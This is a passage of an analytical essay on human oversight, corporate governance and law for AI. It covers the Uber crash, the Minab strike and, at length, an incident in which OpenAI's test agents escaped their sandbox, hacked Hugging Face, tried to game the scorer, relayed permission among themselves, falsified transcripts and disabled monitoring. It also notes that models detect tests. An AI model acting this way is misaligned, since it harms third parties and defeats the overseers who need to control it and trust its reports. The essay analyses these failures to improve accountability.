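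On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people who crossed the road away from a crossing. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

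The Safety Board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

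Vasquez was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job and she didn't do it. But decades of research had shown that people lose concentration when they watch a machine that almost always works, and Uber chose to have one person do that alone at night. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, but Uber faced no criminal charges for its decisions and settled privately.

Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system. Human oversight can therefore weaken accountability as well as fail to catch errors, because it lets the people who chose the system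 blame someone else.

### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182, according to Egypt Independent. Just Security notes that the school shares a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

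The American campaign's reliance on AI is also well established. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify important targets and help choose weapons. Their accounts don't show what part Maven played in this strike.

Most of what the public knows about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base, and officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026) reported much the same from its own sources. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before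 deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more serious claim from three people who spoke to CNN. They said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's own targeting software.

Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the Iranian school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that listed over-reliance on AI as one cause of the strike, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. The article's headline goes further than the investigation by naming only AI.

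Others dispute parts of this account. President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame, but the military's preliminary findings contradicted this, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Outlook India reported in September that Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

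The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings, and Newsweek found that they were still unpublished in late November. Until the findings are published, nobody outside the investigation can say how much the AI contributed.

If the reports about the data are right, a human reviewer could have corrected the mistake only with newer information than the software had. Stanislav Petrov recognised a false alarm in 1983 partly because he could compare it with ground radar. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same outdated record will confirm it. Establishing that a human made the final decision would also not identify who let the record go out of date or who ignored the warnings.

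Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks could help if they compare old records with recent images, but would add little if they used the same data as the original recommendation.

### What improves review

Giving reviewers feedback has the most direct support, though the evidence is still thin. It comes from the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues and from the Joint Research Centre's interviews, in which professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. Where the outcome is never known, as with rejected applicants, an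 employer could have a second recruiter assess a sample of cases without seeing the tool's scores, and then discuss the differences.

The case for giving reviewers more time relies mostly on incidents such as Minab and on arithmetic. If the company with 10,000 decisions spent its 500 hours on the least certain 15% of cases, roughly the share that people handled in the DeepMind study, each case would get 20 minutes instead of three. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) supports this approach. In its fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI seemed confident, and the best policy was to automate the confident cases and leave the uncertain ones to people. But an AI can be confidently wrong, as Xu and colleagues found, so the company should also check a random sample of the rest.

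Extra time also helps by letting reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Green lists this among the more promising methods because people who make a preliminary decision first tend to rely less blindly on the AI.

Reviewers also need the authority to overrule the AI. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. There were only 13 interviewees, all volunteers, but the finding is plausible. A recruiter who expects trouble for missing a hiring target won't reverse many rejections. Some agencies make staff justify each override in writing and get a supervisor's approval, so agreeing with the AI is easier if it requires neither.

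But the authority to override an AI is not enough. American judges can already overrule a risk score whenever they like, and Green's evidence suggests they often do so badly. The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employer could tell recruiters to look for facts the tool doesn't have, such as the reason for a gap in a CV, and not to second-guess how it weighs exam results.

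Planting test errors has strong theoretical support. Yin and colleagues propose replacing a small share of the AI's answers with known mistakes and paying reviewers for each one they catch. In the earlier example, if the company plants errors in 5% of cases, it can get half attention with a bonus of €20 for each planted error the reviewer catches, which costs an average of €0.50 a case. This cost stays the same however accurate the AI becomes. Airports have long used a similar method, in which software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

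The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the tests and relax the rest of the time. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made before. The company must also correct every planted error before it affects anyone, which is easy with a refund and much harder with a medical alert that someone may act on within seconds.

Planted errors also make it practical to measure how well a reviewer performs. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, an audit of 1,000 ordinary cases will contain only about 20 errors. For a reviewer who catches half of all errors, the margin of error is roughly plus or minus 22 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether the reviewer is above the 49% break-even point. With 200 planted errors, the margin falls to about seven points. The audit should also count how many correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes.

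Average results can still hide the most important failures. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* argues for testing people and AI together in difficult situations, because frequent small benefits may come with rare disasters. For example, a nurse may work slightly faster on most days with an AI's help but miss the one patient it wrongly describes as stable.

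Green would require evidence of this kind before a government agency could use an algorithm. Under his proposal for "institutional oversight", the agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it as intended. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be prohibited however well reviewers performed.

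Green's proposal would put the burden on the leaders who choose a system, and the Tempe and Detroit cases suggest it belongs there. The process would be slow. An agency eager to buy a tool could also design an easy test, or present the results to councillors who lack the expertise to question them. The proposal covers only governments, so it would not apply to a private employer's hiring tool unless a regulator demanded similar evidence. Regulators enforcing Article 14 of the AI Act could start by asking the provider how many of the tool's errors recruiters caught in testing, and how many of its good decisions they reversed.

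## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face under all three strategies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI's staff, its leaders and public authorities all had to respond to the break-in, which allows a fairly direct comparison of human oversight, internal governance and law.

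### What happened, and what OpenAI's staff knew

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most of the activity came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August.

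| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission during training | Around this time, one team saw unauthorised internet access and messages between agents |
| 27 June | Probed the research network during an ExploitGym run | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that the run need not stop |
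| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service they were using to exchange messages | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Got back online and began exchanging messages again | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private code and some data | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
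| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | After a new alert, staff began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and published a first account |

The alert that ended the tests came eight days after the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers and 22 days after the June alert that staff had set aside.

The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, to work at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI scored the test, so they could fool the automated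 scorer.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. The attack could not have raised the agents' scores, because they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's scorer did not make.

### Who was watching, and who could stop the test

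No person approved the agents' actions, so there was no human in the loop. On-call staff were only loosely on the loop, since they relied on a security tool to alert them to unusual network activity. OpenAI already had software that searched models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not run it on these tests.

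Staff would have learned much more from the agents' reasoning than they did from the network alerts. One agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. It continued after another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as permission. A rule that agents must wait for approval is of little use if they can get it from each other. Some agents declined to take part.

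The best chance to prevent the attack came on 27 June, when the staff on call had already traced the alert to the test and to the agents' message board. A week later, the leaders who handled the outage did not realise how significant the messages were, although another team had seen some in May. Several employees each knew something important, but apparently nobody put it together, and these failures had little to do with how fast people can react. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs, and says it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run.

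Speed did matter on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including security credentials, in OpenAI's own systems.

Under rules that OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it, so a rule that makes stopping the default is an improvement.

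OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an incident the company has already studied is easier to catch than a new one. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

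People will have to rely on software for much of this work. The agents produced about nine messages or files a minute for more than five days, and many also wrote very long chains of reasoning. METR had to use AI agents for much of its analysis and warns that they were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small passages that the agents under investigation had successfully falsified. OpenAI says none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, but a reviewer who reads only a transcript can't assume that it is unaltered.

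### The training pause and the safety committee

Once OpenAI's management understood what had happened, it immediately stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then allowed some work to resume under tighter controls. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release.

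The new requirements included stronger barriers around high-risk work and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI also began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after these requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

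Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It was also worried about the hacking ability of Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in and whose release it slowed in August. The break-in was therefore not the only reason for the changes.

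The known role of the board's Safety and Security Committee is much smaller. In July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. The company also planned to go through the completed review with the committee and its internal Safety Advisory Group. This does not show whether the committee ordered the pause, set the conditions for a restart or approved the restart. OpenAI also has not said whether the committee's members had heard about the warnings in May and June.

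The committee might not have prevented the attack even if it had used all its powers, because it oversees launches and OpenAI never planned to launch the research model. A board that can veto risky releases may never examine a test like this one.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI had no obligation to give METR access, and by METR's account it was generous. It extended the visit from two days to six and shared more than a thousand transcripts. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to do the work.

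But OpenAI also set the limits. It could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the terms, though METR could state whether important information was missing. METR's questions covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how the company investigated and planned to fix the problem. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from METR about the agents, but very little about the people who let the tests continue.

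METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a hostile report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of the investigation, wanted investigators to have the same access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, required by law if companies refused. METR had already urged companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

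Public pressure may also have helped. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The next day OpenAI promised to publish a technical report.

### How officials found out

Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Commission could do little in response at the time because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August.

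In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The questions were sensible, but the Commission asked them about four months after the attack.

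It is unclear whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident. The AI Act already required providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but it defines these mainly by their results, such as death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. An intrusion that copied code and credentials may not qualify. The Act's exemption for research and testing would also help OpenAI more with the unreleased model than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

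A duty to report might not have given officials much earlier notice either. OpenAI published its first account a day after it linked its agents to the attack. Such a duty would have helped more if it had covered the warnings in May and June, when the agents had already got online but OpenAI did not yet know of any serious harm to outsiders.

California's SB 53 raises a similar problem. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether that describes agents that were mostly trying to cheat on a test.

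Hugging Face also turned to criminal law. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that it reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge.

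### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business in a San Francisco court. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he had begun investigating after the attack. Other states jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

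California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI endangered the public by developing models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about how safely it tested them. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct.

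Much of the case may depend on what OpenAI could foresee. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI attributes it to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the agents did rely on security flaws that nobody had previously reported. OpenAI may well be right that it could not have predicted how they would reach Hugging Face, but the risk that they would escape somehow was much easier to predict after May, when agents had already reached the internet without permission. It is therefore hard to find Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap here, because people at OpenAI could have stopped the tests even if they couldn't predict what the agents would do.

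An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with Bonta's office. The comparison with other companies might weaken a claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

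Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI still admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number doesn't show how serious each incident was, and OpenAI had said in July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

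Their accounts of the discovery also differ. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI says that its own alert came first, on 19 July, and that contact with Hugging Face the next day helped it make the connection. The case is at its earliest stage, and the court has not tested any of these claims.

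### The five tests applied

| Test | Human oversight | Internal governance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Staff saw network alerts, but no monitor read the agents' reasoning | The committee received briefings from the company | Officials relied at first on OpenAI's public statements, and California disputes its response to subpoenas |
| Independence | Staff worked for the company running the test | Committee members sat on OpenAI's own board | Authorities did not depend on OpenAI |
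| Power to stop | Staff could stop the tests, and did so on 19 July | Management paused training; the committee's part is unknown | The Commission's powers came too late, and California needs a court order |
| Consequences for the actor | OpenAI has announced none for individuals | OpenAI accepted delays and costs | No penalty so far |
| Ability to keep up | Staff missed the attack by days and then took hours to begin stopping the tests | Management changed its practices within weeks | California sued after four months |

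Hugging Face detected, contained and disclosed the intrusion while OpenAI's tests were still running, before any of the three strategies took effect. Among the three, human oversight came first, followed by action from OpenAI's management and then from public authorities. The oversight that ended the tests came after the attack was over, too late to protect Hugging Face.

Outsiders know most of what they do about the attack because management chose to publish and to invite METR. A less open company could have told them much less. The state's investigation produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and a court may eventually force OpenAI to disclose what its staff and directors knew in May and June, which METR could not examine.

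None of the three strategies has yet led to a penalty for OpenAI. The training pause was costly, but the company chose it and could end it. In Bovens's terms, the lawsuit comes closest to accountability, because OpenAI must answer to a court that can question it and order it to pay or change its practices.

One incident can't establish which strategy works best. Nobody had to approve the agents' actions, so the break-in doesn't show whether a person in the loop would have caught the attack. The committee is not known to have tried to stop anything, and the Commission did not yet have its powers. A break-in is also very different from a biased hiring tool, which may harm thousands of people without triggering an alert.

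Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta found escapes similar to OpenAI's in their own tests, and that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, mostly Anthropic's. The Hugging Face case was unusually visible because the victim was a technology company that noticed the attack and published what it found. A smaller organisation might not have noticed, leaving OpenAI to find the connection by itself.

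## How law, boards and human oversight depend on one another

Suppose a recruiter notices that her employer's hiring tool keeps rejecting women who took a career break. She can reverse the rejections she sees, but she can't change the tool. A board at the tool's developer could insist on a fix if it knew about the problem. A regulator could warn every other employer that uses the tool, but it sees even less of the evidence than the board does.

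*Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes treating developers, users and regulators as one system. A public office would define standard tests for each high-risk use of AI. Developers would run the tests themselves and publish the results in a registry, where an employer could compare two hiring tools before buying one. Grabowicz and colleagues expect developers to compete on these results even if the office has no power to bar them from the market. They oppose compulsory licences, which they think would mainly shut out small developers.

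The rival view is that extra layers of checking can make a system less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at a nuclear site could weaken its security. Guards may relax if they assume that others are watching, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks. A single fault can also defeat several protections at once. In hiring, a recruiter may quickly approve an AI tool's rejections because an auditor has passed the tool, while the auditor may have passed it partly because a recruiter would check the results. If an applicant later complains, each can blame the other, which is another example of Nissenbaum's problem of many hands.

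Which view is right about a particular arrangement depends largely on whether a named person has to answer for each layer and whether each layer has evidence of its own. An outsider can check both. Legislators have so far done more about the first.

### Who can enforce duties about internal oversight

Several laws and agreements now require companies to organise their own oversight.

| Source of the duty | Who must comply | Who can enforce it | What other people can do |
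|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 17 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, or the AI Office if the provider also made the underlying model | Complain to the authority |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Complain to the authority |
| EU code of practice | Model providers that signed it | The AI Office, through the duties in the Act itself | Report problems to the Office |
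| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The attorney general, and employees in cases of retaliation | Report a critical safety incident to the state |
| OpenAI's 2025 commitments | OpenAI | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Ask the attorneys general to act |

The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and record-keeping. The provider must also have an "accountability framework" that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for in each of these areas. If a hiring tool marked down women, an investigator could look up who was responsible for checking for that. Small companies can meet these requirements in proportion to their size.

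Article 17 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a board or give anyone the power to block a release. A provider could let its head of sales approve launches. A draft European standard from October 2025 would turn the article into controls that organisations can audit, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. But the developer of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to audit the developer before it sells the tool. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, which applies mainly to some biometric systems, an outside body examines the provider's quality system and then monitors it.

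The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If a deployer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may still put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the tool and inform both the provider and the relevant authority. The recruiter's suspicion could therefore lead to a repair that helps applicants at other companies, if her employer takes it seriously.

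Employers can still decide how to organise this oversight, and some may do it only on paper. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that companies tend to point to an organisation chart when asked about their overseers. The chart doesn't show whether the recruiter has been trained or has ever overruled the tool. Unlike Green's proposal for institutional oversight, Article 26 doesn't require evidence that overseers catch errors. Both articles will apply to hiring tools only from December 2027.

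### The EU code of practice

The EU's code for providers of the most capable models is more specific about internal bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the commitments. A company can meet the one on internal governance by dividing the work between four groups:

- a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk;
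- the executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates;
- another executive, who may not run research or products, supports and monitors them;
- an internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the arrangement is adequate.

Banks divide responsibility for risk in much the same way. The code also requires the company to give the people responsible for risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This could matter a great deal for a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which depends on briefings from management. The AI Office could ask whether the committee has staff who can run tests themselves.

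Because the code is voluntary, the Office can fine a company for breaching the AI Act but not simply for departing from the code. Still, a signatory that ignores the code gives up its easiest way of showing that it complies with the Act. Some of the code's wording is also weak. For example, it mentions protection from retaliation only as one possible sign of a "healthy risk culture".

The code's rules on incidents are firmer. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can be a cyberattack, within five days of learning that its model was involved. This supports the view that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, although the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident is less clear. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, would probably have been more useful to officials than the five-day report because it must analyse the root cause.

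The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned in 2025 that the Office needed far more people, and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. A year later, when the Commission's powers took effect, the Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff.

### SB 53 and whistleblowers

California instead lets each large developer design its own oversight. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer's published framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it follows its own procedures. A company without a safety board can comply by describing other practices. But if a company promises in its framework that a committee will review every release, and executives skip the review, the attorney general can seek a penalty.

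In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex coding model, *Fortune* reported (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The group could not sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties.

Employees have more direct rights. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger or breach exists. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same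 without the report.

Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update each person who reports every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in them. A board that otherwise hears mainly from management would also hear from the staff who run the tests, though the reports might not reach it until long after a release.

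Under SB 53, covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. In May 2026, when a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission, a safety researcher who believed the company was breaking its published framework could have gone to the attorney general under SB 53. An engineer who maintained the network might have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

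The last amendments weakened the bill. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers often hire outside specialists to attack their models before release, so some of the people best placed to notice a danger lost this protection.

### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

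OpenAI's safety committee has stronger legal support than most internal boards because OpenAI needed permission to restructure. OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit, and attorneys general supervise charities. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's new structure in return for commitments.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee within the nonprofit and gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have asked about the July tests even though OpenAI never planned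 to sell the research model.

OpenAI must warn the California attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. These terms remove a common weakness of internal boards, which is that management can quietly abolish them or reduce their powers.

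Delaware obtained similar commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". In practice, if the committee approves a dangerous model, members of the public can't sue and have to rely on one of two elected attorneys general, who both have many other duties.

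The campaign group Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, had mixed feelings about the result. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it called the terms a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan and said the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. But part of the committee's authority comes from a 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to prefer speed.

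*Not For Private Gain* also raised the concern that almost the same people sat on both boards. If they were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's control would mean very little. A year later, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to the campaigners' *OpenAI Report Card*. This overlap is a concrete example of the "false comfort" objection, because an outsider might count the two boards as two separate checks.

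The attorneys general have at least kept scrutinising OpenAI. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware served the company with an investigative subpoena. In May, a coalition of more than 50 organisations had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta sued in November under consumer protection and public nuisance law, so the case may never settle what the committee should have done.

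### The records regulators depend on

Bonta's case also illustrates how much public authorities depend on companies' own monitoring. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. The state could make that comparison only because someone at OpenAI had noticed and recorded the incidents. A company that monitored its agents less closely could honestly have reported a lower number.

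Good record-keeping can therefore make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Some companies will respond by writing less down, often on their lawyers' advice. The EU code tries to reassure companies by stating that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also requires signatories to track key risk management decisions, and to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. If an authority later asked why a company had released a model, it could then see who objected and what answer they got.

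Reviewers produce useful records too, especially when they disagree with the software. A recruiter who reverses three rejections of women with career breaks may not suspect a fault. If recruiters at 40 employers each reverse three, the software almost certainly has one, but only someone who sees all 120 cases can tell. The developer or a regulator could collect them if the recruiters write down their reasons.

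Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. An applicant who first suspects discrimination after eight months may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the evidence. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring employers to keep the logs for as long as an applicant can bring a claim.

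### Why several checks can fail together

The value of another layer of checking depends on how often it fails at the same time as the others. Suppose a developer's safety committee misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time, an outside auditor misses it 30% of the time and the deployer's reviewer misses it 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

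0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024

or 2.4%. Three mediocre checks together would catch nearly 98% of these faults.

Now suppose that all three rely on the same test by the developer. The test is wrong 10% of the time, and when it is wrong, everyone misses the fault. The rest of the time, they perform as before. The chance that all three miss the fault is now

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.024 = 0.1216

or about 12.2%, roughly five times as high. Part of the increase arises because the bad test makes each check less accurate, with miss rates of 28%, 37% and 46%. But independent checks with those higher rates would all miss only 4.8% of the faults. Most of the increase comes from failing together.

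The company could add a fourth check that misses 30% of faults. If the new checker relies on the same test as the others, the share of faults that every check misses falls only from 12.2% to 10.6%, and adding more such checks could never bring it below 10%. If the new checker gathers its own evidence and makes independent mistakes, the share falls to 3.6%. A regulator with a small budget would therefore do better to run a few tests of its own than to read every developer's report more carefully.

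The same calculation applies to Sagan's point about relaxed guards. Three reviewers who count on each other and miss 60% of faults each would together miss 21.6% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), slightly more than one attentive reviewer who misses 20%. The three would have to become very careless before they did worse than one good reviewer, so relaxed guards are a weaker objection to layers than the shared test is.

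Checks on AI often rely on the same tests. A company's committee, its auditor and the AI Office may all read the same evaluation of a model. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them could mislead all three, although an experienced committee member may distrust a result that looks too good. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect simulations, so evidence from real use, such as incident reports and reviewers' overrides, is especially valuable.

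### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

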